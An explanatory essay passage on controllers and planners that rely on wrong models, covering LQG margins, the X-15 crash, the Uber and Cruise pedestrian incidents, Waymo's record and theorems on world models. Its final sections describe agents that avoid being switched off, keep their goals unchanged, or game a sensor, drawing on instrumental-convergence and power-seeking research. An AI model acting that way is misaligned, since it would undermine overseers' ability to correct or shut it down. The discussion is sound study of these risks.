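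The problem starts with the filter rather than the regulator, since the same multiplier of 10 would work for any m above 0.2 if sensors measured both states. The filter's equations treat every unexpected reading as sensor noise or as a disturbance that pushes both states equally. An actuator that is too strong pushes only x₂, in step with the controller's own commands, so the filter's error in estimating the state depends on what the controller has just done.

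This controller's cost function captures what the designer wanted, so an alignment researcher examining its objective would find nothing wrong. The fault lies entirely in its predictions.

Doyle's result rules out a guarantee that holds for every LQG controller, but any particular one tolerates some error. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller built on an estimated model remains stable if the model's error is below a bound, and that its shortfall from optimal performance then grows only with the square of the error. The bound depends on the individual system and can be tiny. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant that tolerates actuator strengths only from 0.9802 to 1.0007. The same paper notes that plants that are stable on their own can also have poor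 margins. A learning system that found the optimal controller for such a plant by trial and error would end up with the same margins.

Other designs keep good margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) adds a disturbance estimator to an LQR controller for an aircraft that tends to roll from side to side. At the flight condition tested, the estimator puts an upper limit on the gain of one measurement, but that limit is 32 decibels, or a factor of about 40. The LQR guarantee covers the actuators in this design, and the margins at the sensors come from a separate calculation. Doyle had recommended that engineers do this kind of check for each LQG design.

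### The X-15 and adaptive control

A controller whose model may be wrong could perhaps correct itself in flight. NASA and the US Air Force tried this in the 1960s on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. The air near the top of its climb was so thin that moving the tail surfaces had almost no effect. Their effect grew quickly on the way down, so a gain that suited one part of the flight could be badly wrong for another.

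NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96, the adaptive control system on the third X-15. Its internal model represented how fast the aircraft should rotate in response to the pilot's stick, not how the aircraft actually behaved. The system compared this ideal rate with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A "gain changer" raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, because the system adjusted the gain in flight according to how the aircraft responded.

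The system flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. It damped wobbles early in re-entry, before the forces built up.

The gain changer used the size of an oscillation in one frequency band as a proxy for stability, and this proxy could be wrong in two ways. Electrical noise registered as oscillation and drove the gain down. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask a real oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The tail surfaces would then swing at their maximum speed in a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a limit cycle in one could leave the pilot without control of the other. On two flights the pilot briefly lost roll control for this reason.

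On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre went too far and left the nose drifting to the right. Adams switched to manual control of the small steering rockets and, the evidence suggests, misread an instrument that had two display modes. Staff in the control room had no display of heading, and told Adams that the flight was in "real good shape" about half a minute before he called "I'm in a spin".

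Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, diving upside down but with a good chance of landing, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*. Seven seconds later the MH-96 adaptive controller went into a limit cycle, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second as the air grew denser. After 17 seconds the aircraft broke up.

The accident board concluded that distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo had let the aircraft drift off its heading, and that the MH-96 then caused it to break up. Barshi and colleagues agree about the break-up but trace the accident to the arcing motor, and find no evidence of vertigo during the climb or the experiments. They think ground control had enough warning to abort the mission, and that Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle by switching the MH-96 off when changing to manual control. As with the cut-out switches on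 the 737 MAX, being able to disconnect the system was of little use to an overloaded pilot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the X-15 crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

A rival reconstruction puts more weight on the tail surfaces. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface. Their simulated aircraft drifted, spun and went into a limit cycle much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability recovered from the same fault. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, but a simulation can't support that conclusion. Theirs did not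 reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and they assumed the 80% loss. Their proof covers weakened actuators with known limits, which is the fault they chose to simulate.

NASA (2015) reports that engineers explained the limit cycle with describing functions, a classical method that approximates a component such as a speed-limited actuator by its effect on a steady oscillation. Orr warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the limit cycle. The weakness wasn't peculiar to the X-15. Safonov and Fan recount that studies at MIT in 1980 found vanishingly small margins in the standard adaptive algorithms of the day. Even so, NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces concepts in the adaptive controller of the agency's Space Launch System rocket to the X-15.

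### Designing for a set of wrong models

Robust control, which grew out of disappointments with LQG, uses a fixed controller designed for many possible plants. The engineer specifies how far the real plant might be from the model, then looks for a controller that keeps the system stable for every plant within that distance.

The basic test is the small-gain theorem, and Doyle's plant shows how it works. If the actuator is stronger than modelled by a fraction ε, the excess acts like a stray command. With f and d at 10, the controller responds to a slow stray command with a command 100 times as large, and the actuator adds a fraction ε of that as a new stray command. The stray commands die away if 100ε is less than 1, so the limit is again 1%. The theorem applies the same test at every frequency. It is conservative because it doesn't account for the sign of the error. It allows only 1% in either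 direction, although this controller can tolerate an actuator 7% too weak.

An engineer can reduce the amplification by making the filter depend less on its model. For example, if the filter corrects its estimate of x₂ by 19 times the unexpected part of the reading instead of 10 times, and nothing else changes, the amplification falls from 100 to 10.

| Controller for Doyle's plant (q = σ = 60) | Actuator strengths it tolerates | Average cost if the model is right |
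|---|---|---|
| Sensors measure both states | Above 0.2 | 3,000 |
| Optimal filter | 0.93 to 1.01 | 8,000 |
| Filter with a stronger correction to x₂ | 0.72 to 1.10 | About 13,600 |

When the model is right, the altered filter performs 70% worse on the measure the optimal controller minimizes, because it lets more sensor noise through to the actuator. But the altered filter still works when the actuator is 5% stronger than modelled, and the optimal filter doesn't. A better redesign might reduce the loss in performance but couldn't eliminate it, because the optimal controller is by definition the best one for the plant it was designed for.

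The methods of the 1980s made this trade-off systematic. H-infinity control minimises the worst amplification at any frequency. In 1982, Doyle introduced a technique that handles several separate errors together, because a system can pass a test of each actuator alone and still fail when two are slightly off. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) writes, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." Part of the compromise is that H-infinity design treats random noise as if an adversary had chosen it. Doyle also says the old LQR guarantees had no practical value.

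Engineers still face this trade-off. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares controllers for the mirrors of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Every pure LQG design that beat the hand-tuned controller on both of the paper's performance measures had poor phase margins, meaning it tolerated only small timing errors. The margins got worse as the designers put more weight on the detector's range. The paper quotes Doyle's abstract and adds an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem, which restores the margins while keeping noise low.

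All these methods need someone to say how wrong the model could be. If the stated bound is too small, the real plant may lie outside it, in which case the proof doesn't apply. If the bound is too large, performance suffers, and as it grows, eventually no solution exists. For example, no fixed linear controller can stabilise Doyle's plant both when the actuator works normally and when it is wired backwards. An engineer can find a reasonable bound for an actuator's strength by testing a batch. The X-15's electrical fault was much harder to bound, because it came from an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions. Managers didn't require such tests for equipment they didn't consider critical to the flight.

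## Self-driving cars: planning on predictions of other people

A self-driving car plans its path around what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do in the next few seconds, so its world model has to include them. Errors in that part of the model are hard to bound because engineers cannot test people in batches as they test actuators.

### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving cars repeat the same five stages many times a second:

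1. In perception, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect objects, and software sorts them into classes such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian.
2. In tracking, the software links detections of the same object over time, which gives its speed and heading.
3. In prediction, it works out one or more likely paths for each object.
4. In planning, it compares possible paths for the car with the predicted paths of everything else, and picks one that makes progress without a conflict.
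5. In actuation, the steering, throttle and brakes carry out the first moments of the plan.

Repeating the cycle gives the car feedback. If a cyclist brakes unexpectedly, the next cycle starts from the cyclist's new position. But each stage relies on the previous stage's output, so the planner can't avoid a person whom the prediction stage has wrongly placed in another lane.

### The death in Tempe

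On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered as the car approached at about 45 mph:

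| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
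| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was assigned the goal of continuing along it. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay still. The woman had been crossing for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object.

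A correct classification might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could infer that someone was crossing only from their movement, and only if it classified them as a pedestrian without interruption. Uber's staff knew that people also cross away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians.

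At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner planned to steer to the right of an object it treated as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, the prediction had changed and the swerve would no longer work. Avoiding a crash now required harder braking than Uber allowed, which was a deceleration of at most 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted a bicycle moving along the next lane.

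Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash altogether. In Tempe, hard braking could no longer do so, and 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was doing 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, an instant before it hit the pedestrian. Uber later let braking increase faster, by up to 20 m/s² each second. With that limit and no one-second delay, the car would have slowed to roughly 23 mph by the same spot.

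The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator had spent a third of the drive looking down, and a phone account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

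So a much simpler system would probably have saved her, and a better planner might have done so with more time to spare. After the crash, Uber made its software keep an object's history when its classification changed, added crossing mid-block as a possible goal, and removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation, the new software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and avoided the collision.

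### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired.

Cruise's software had tracked the woman and the other car accurately, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's, not what would happen if the two met. Exponent thinks the Cruise car might have hit her anyway. To avoid her, it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, and it started at 0.25 seconds. A human driver would probably have hit her too.

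The car struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. The software then chose between an emergency stop and a less drastic response, pulling over to the outermost lane, based on where its tracker had last placed the object it hit. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the object could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software registered a collision with the side of the car and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't accept this as a place to stop because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map. The car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman underneath.

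This second injury happened only because the car both planned a manoeuvre and had a false picture of its situation. A car that always stayed put after any contact would not have dragged her, even with the same false picture. A car that could pull over would not have dragged her either if it had correctly registered a frontal collision, because that called for an emergency stop. Even after misreading the collision, the car would probably have stayed where it was if its map had been correct.

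Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no single response is safe in every situation, and that the same command can have different physical results depending on the surroundings. Driving forward 20 feet is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if a person is under the car.

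The manoeuvre ended 8.8 seconds after the first contact, when a check that used no model of people detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the company had relied on a video to inform officials in meetings, and that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm found no proof of intent to mislead.

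An alignment researcher who examined the two cars' goals would have found nothing unusual. Uber's car was meant to follow its route while avoiding collisions and false alarms, and Cruise's car was meant to get out of traffic. Asking when a command is unsafe, as analysts do in STPA, would have been more useful, because that question applies directly to withholding braking or moving off after a crash.

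### Accumulating errors and overrated plans

Wang and colleagues describe two general problems with planning on a learned model. Errors can accumulate over the predicted steps, and the search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

If software treats someone walking at 1.4 metres per second as stationary, its prediction of their position is off by 1.4 metres after one second and by 7 metres, or about two lanes, after five. The position error grows faster when the acceleration is wrong. If a driver ahead brakes at 2 m/s² and the software predicts a steady speed, the predicted position is off by 1 metre after one second and 25 metres after five.

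Models that feed each prediction into the next can do worse still. Suppose each step makes the existing error 10% larger and adds another 1 centimetre. The total error is about 16 centimetres after 10 steps and nearly 12 metres after 50. Without the 10% growth, it would be half a metre after 50 steps.

Replanning in every cycle limits the effect of prediction errors, because the car carries out only the start of each plan before it gets new measurements. This doesn't help if every cycle repeats the same mistake, as happened in Tempe. A shorter horizon also reduces accumulated error, but the planner may then miss a hazard until the car can no longer stop. Uber's car had to look at least 2.1 seconds ahead at 45 mph, and control engineers have built safety filters based on such braking distances.

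The second problem would occur even if the model were right on average. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. It picks the plan with the highest estimate, and on average that estimate will be about 2.5 units too high. With 1,000 plans the average overestimate is about 3.2 units, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9.

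Searching is still better than choosing a plan at random if the plans really differ in value. If their true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, the best-looking of 100 plans will appear about 3.5 units better than average but turn out to be about 1.8 units better.

The danger is greater when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose a planner compares 50 familiar manoeuvres, whose estimates are typically off by half a unit, with 50 unfamiliar ones, whose estimates are typically off by two units. Even if every unfamiliar manoeuvre is really two units worse, the planner will choose one of them more than nine times in ten, because at least one will usually have a large error in its favour. MOPO, one of the defences in Wang and colleagues' survey, subtracts a penalty from the score wherever the model is uncertain, so its effectiveness depends on how well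 that uncertainty is estimated.

Uber's planner rated its planned swerve too highly 1.5 seconds before impact, because the swerve would have worked only if the woman had stood still. The published log doesn't list the plans the planner rejected, so we can't tell from it whether comparing many options made the mistake more likely. As with the LQG controllers, a plan can be the best one according to the model and still fail on the road.

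### Waymo's crash record

These two problems might suggest that cars which plan more will crash more. The largest set of road data points the other way. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
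|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Some of the biggest reductions are in crashes where predicting what other people will do matters. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was smaller, with 88 instead of 169. That count covers crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

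Waymo takes its own crash data from reports required by federal rules, and the data for human drivers from police records and mileage data for the same counties. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported to police nationally. It doesn't adjust the human rate for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day.

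Waymo's staff produced these figures, but they used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data so that others can check them. Analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare to support a firm comparison on their own. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three deaths if humans had driven Waymo's distance.

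The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's advantage therefore shows that the whole system is safer than ordinary driving on these streets, but not how much of the advantage comes from better prediction and planning. Uber's simulation is more direct evidence of this because it replayed the same crash with better software. However, it covers only one crash, and Uber ran it.

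### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

A self-driving car can have a good overall record and still repeat a mistake that few people would make. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also mentions that Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

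The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, one of them while a student was crossing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had finished installing its fix. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

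Other recalls followed in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo responded at first by restricting where and in what weather the cars drove. A summer recall covered cars that entered freeway construction zones at speed. *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* quotes the company's explanation that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

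In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One dealt with cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened 11 times in October and early November without causing a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a fix. The crash comparison leaves out freeways, so none of this affects it.

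The other recall followed a collision in May. A police officer had waved a Waymo to a stop, and the car obeyed. When passing traffic briefly hid the officer, according to AutoSpies, the car treated the way as clear, moved off and hit another vehicle. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the same problem, in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle and its model predicts a clear path. Uber's planner also lacked earlier information, in its case because the software had discarded the woman's previous positions.

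### Hazards without a broken part

Investigators found no failed component that explained either the Tempe crash or the dragging in San Francisco. The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so following it would not have been enough to prevent either incident. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when a system works as designed. It appeared in preliminary form in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and in full in 2022.

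The standard covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in what a system is designed to do or how well it can do it. In Tempe, one shortcoming was in the specification, because the software did not account for people crossing mid-block. In San Francisco, the shortcoming was in performance, because the sensors and tracker could not locate a person lying against the bumper. Such a shortcoming causes harm only when a particular situation, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes it.

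The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazards, engineers can improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, then test whether the risk is now acceptable. They look for unknown hazards with varied simulations, long test drives and monitoring after release. The annexes list STPA as one method for finding hazards.

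Uber knew mid-block crossings were a hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for them. The designers could have required the software to handle them before the cars drove at 45 mph. A person trapped under a car that has registered a side collision is much harder to anticipate.

Long test drives can reveal unknown hazards but can't rule them out. If a type of event has never happened in N miles of driving, engineers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 3 per N miles. For an event that has never happened in Waymo's 271 million miles, that limit is about once in 90 million miles. The calculation assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but a software update can change how a car behaves in situations it used to handle safely. Engineers therefore have to check each update against the old hazards as well as the one it is meant to fix.

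## What has been proved about agents that can reach many goals

After the Tempe crash, investigators could look up what the car's software had predicted at each moment, because its designers had made prediction a separate stage. Many systems that learn by trial and error have no such stage. Engineers call them model-free, because training adjusts the policy directly and nobody builds a predictor. One recent theorem gives reason to doubt that having no separate predictor would stop a robot from finding a plan like warming the sensor, if the robot can reach many different goals. Another concerns whether such systems would take similar steps, such as avoiding being switched off, even if their goals were very different.

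### Must a good controller contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published a paper called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Its proof supports a much weaker claim than the title, but researchers still cite the title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts the theorem and counts a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

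In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, even if that outcome is undesirable, so a furnace that always kept a room at 5°C would be perfect. Some of the best regulators switch at random between actions that have the same result. If we exclude those as needlessly complicated, each of the remaining best regulators follows a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

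*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a rule may contain no information at all. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather with the furnace off, the simplest perfect regulator never turns the furnace on. This regulator counts as a model of the weather even though it ignores it. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026). *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement for agents with limited senses. It shows that an observer can always describe an agent that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its surroundings, but those beliefs may be trivial, and the observer chooses whether to describe the agent this way.

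Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. The simple cruise controller described earlier loses about 0.05 mph on a steady hill because it needs some remaining error to hold the throttle open. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the argument that a controller that gets information about disturbances only from the error loses that information as the error reaches zero. Engineers solve this by including a term that sums past errors. When the error is zero, this sum stays constant, like the slope of the hill, so it can hold the throttle open by itself.

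Francis and Wonham proved that if a controller for a linear system removes the error completely, and still does so when the plant changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For evenly spaced rolling hills, the copy would be an oscillator with the same frequency as the hills. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out conditions under which engineers can build such controllers for nonlinear systems too. But the copy describes only the disturbance, not what would happen under each action the controller might take, so it isn't enough for planning.

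### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent able to reach enough different goals must contain a world model in the stronger sense. The proof assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in.

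A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can include sequences of sub-goals and alternatives between them. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Depth differs from the planning horizon because an "eventually" sub-goal can take any number of steps.

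The theorem applies to what the paper calls a bounded goal-conditioned agent, which chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. Two numbers, n and δ, describe its competence. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot gets the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or was trained.

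Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a furnace is to warm a cold room within the hour. The true probability P is 0.9, but the experimenter can only give the agent goals and watch what it does. The experimenter picks a number k and sets a goal with two alternatives:

- Press button A, then run the furnace in the cold room ten times, with the room warming **at most k** times.
- Press button B, then run the furnace in the cold room ten times, with the room warming **more than k** times.

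The first button press commits the agent to one alternative, and a perfect agent chooses the more likely one. The experimenter then repeats the question for other values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | B |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | B |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |

The agent switches buttons at k = 9, and dividing 9 by the 10 attempts gives the right probability. If the furnace worked only half the time, the agent would switch at 5. The experimenter needs only the button presses, so nobody has to run the furnace. By asking similar questions about every state and action, the experimenter can recover all the transition probabilities.

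An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the alternatives are nearly equal. With δ = 0.1, it can do so only if the worse alternative is at least 90% as likely as the better one. No row of the table is that close, so this agent also switches at 9. The proof requires the agent to be good only at either-or goals of this kind.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Let N be the number of attempts and k* the value at which the agent switches. Because the agent presses A at k*, the probability of at most k* successes must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.47 for δ = 0.1. Because it pressed B at k* − 1, the probability of k* or more successes must be at least as high. Both conditions can hold only if k* is near NP, the average number of successes. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, k* is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of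 NP.

Dividing by N gives the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt consists of two sub-goals, running the furnace in the cold room and getting a particular result, and the button press adds one more. N attempts therefore need a depth of n = 2N + 1, and the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Depth n | Attempts N | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
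|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it can achieve that rate at depth 1,001, its choices contain about as much information as those of a far more reliable agent at depth 101.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent can behave as though the event never happens. Reducing the bound to half the true probability would take a depth of about 880. Many accidents are rare events, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still have a model that omits the events a safety engineer most needs it to include.

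Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, so in this small world at least, agents only had to be competent on average for it to work. The error shrank with depth at roughly the rate the theorem would predict.

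### Agents that care only about the next step

A companion theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal a world model through its choices. To warm a room within the hour, it only has to know that turning the furnace on is more likely to work than leaving it off. It makes the same choice whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choices can show which action is better, but each probability, taken alone, could still be anything from 0 to 1.

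This result has some bearing on proposals to train AI systems with short horizons. It shows that an agent can be perfect at next-step goals without a world model, but not that short-horizon agents lack one. The one-hour planner in the heated room, for example, had a model and used it for every decision. Anyone who wants to rule out a model therefore has to look inside the agent or test it on longer goals.

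### What designers can and cannot conclude

The theorem assumes a much simpler world than a street or an office. A car can't see a pedestrian behind a van, and a software update or a new road layout changes how likely an action is to have a given result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to worlds that the agent sees only in part. It also covers agents that choose at random, as long as they have more than half the best possible chance of success, though the recovered model is then less accurate. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent has to be good at far fewer goals. The world still has to be finite, and its probabilities have to stay fixed.

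Within these limits, a design that shows no world model is no evidence that the system lacks one. In the heated room, a planner whose model left out the sensor could not find the plan to warm the sensor. Designers can't assume that a system has such a gap if it reaches many deep goals involving the heater and the sensor, even if they never gave it a predictor. They can still assume so for a thermostat or MCAS, each of which had a single fixed job.

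Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They suggest that overseers could extract this model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The method needs a list of the world's states and separate questions about each transition, so it would need to become far more efficient before anyone could use it on an AI agent working on the internet.

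### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many different final goals would lead intelligent agents to the same instrumental goals (those that help with other goals), including staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that survival would help this robot only until it had delivered the coffee, so agents with broad, long-lasting goals are the greater worry.

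Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor leads to three, and the robot will stay permanently in whichever room it enters. Someone who knows nothing about the robot's goals might draw each room's reward from the same distribution. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best, so the best room is on the right three times in four. A robot that cares about the long run will go right in those cases, without valuing choice itself.

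The argument doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the highest reward on the right. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They start with any reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each action. If the states on the right include a copy of everything available on the left, at least as many results favour going right as going left.

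They also define a state's power as the average, over many reward functions, of how well the best policy could do from there. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the highest total reward obtainable from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there already, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left corridor has a power of 1/2, the average value of one room. The right corridor has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three.

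Foresight affects the robot's choice here, as it did in the heated room. If the corridors also carry rewards, a robot with γ = 0 compares only the corridors and goes right half the time. As γ approaches 1, that share rises towards three-quarters.

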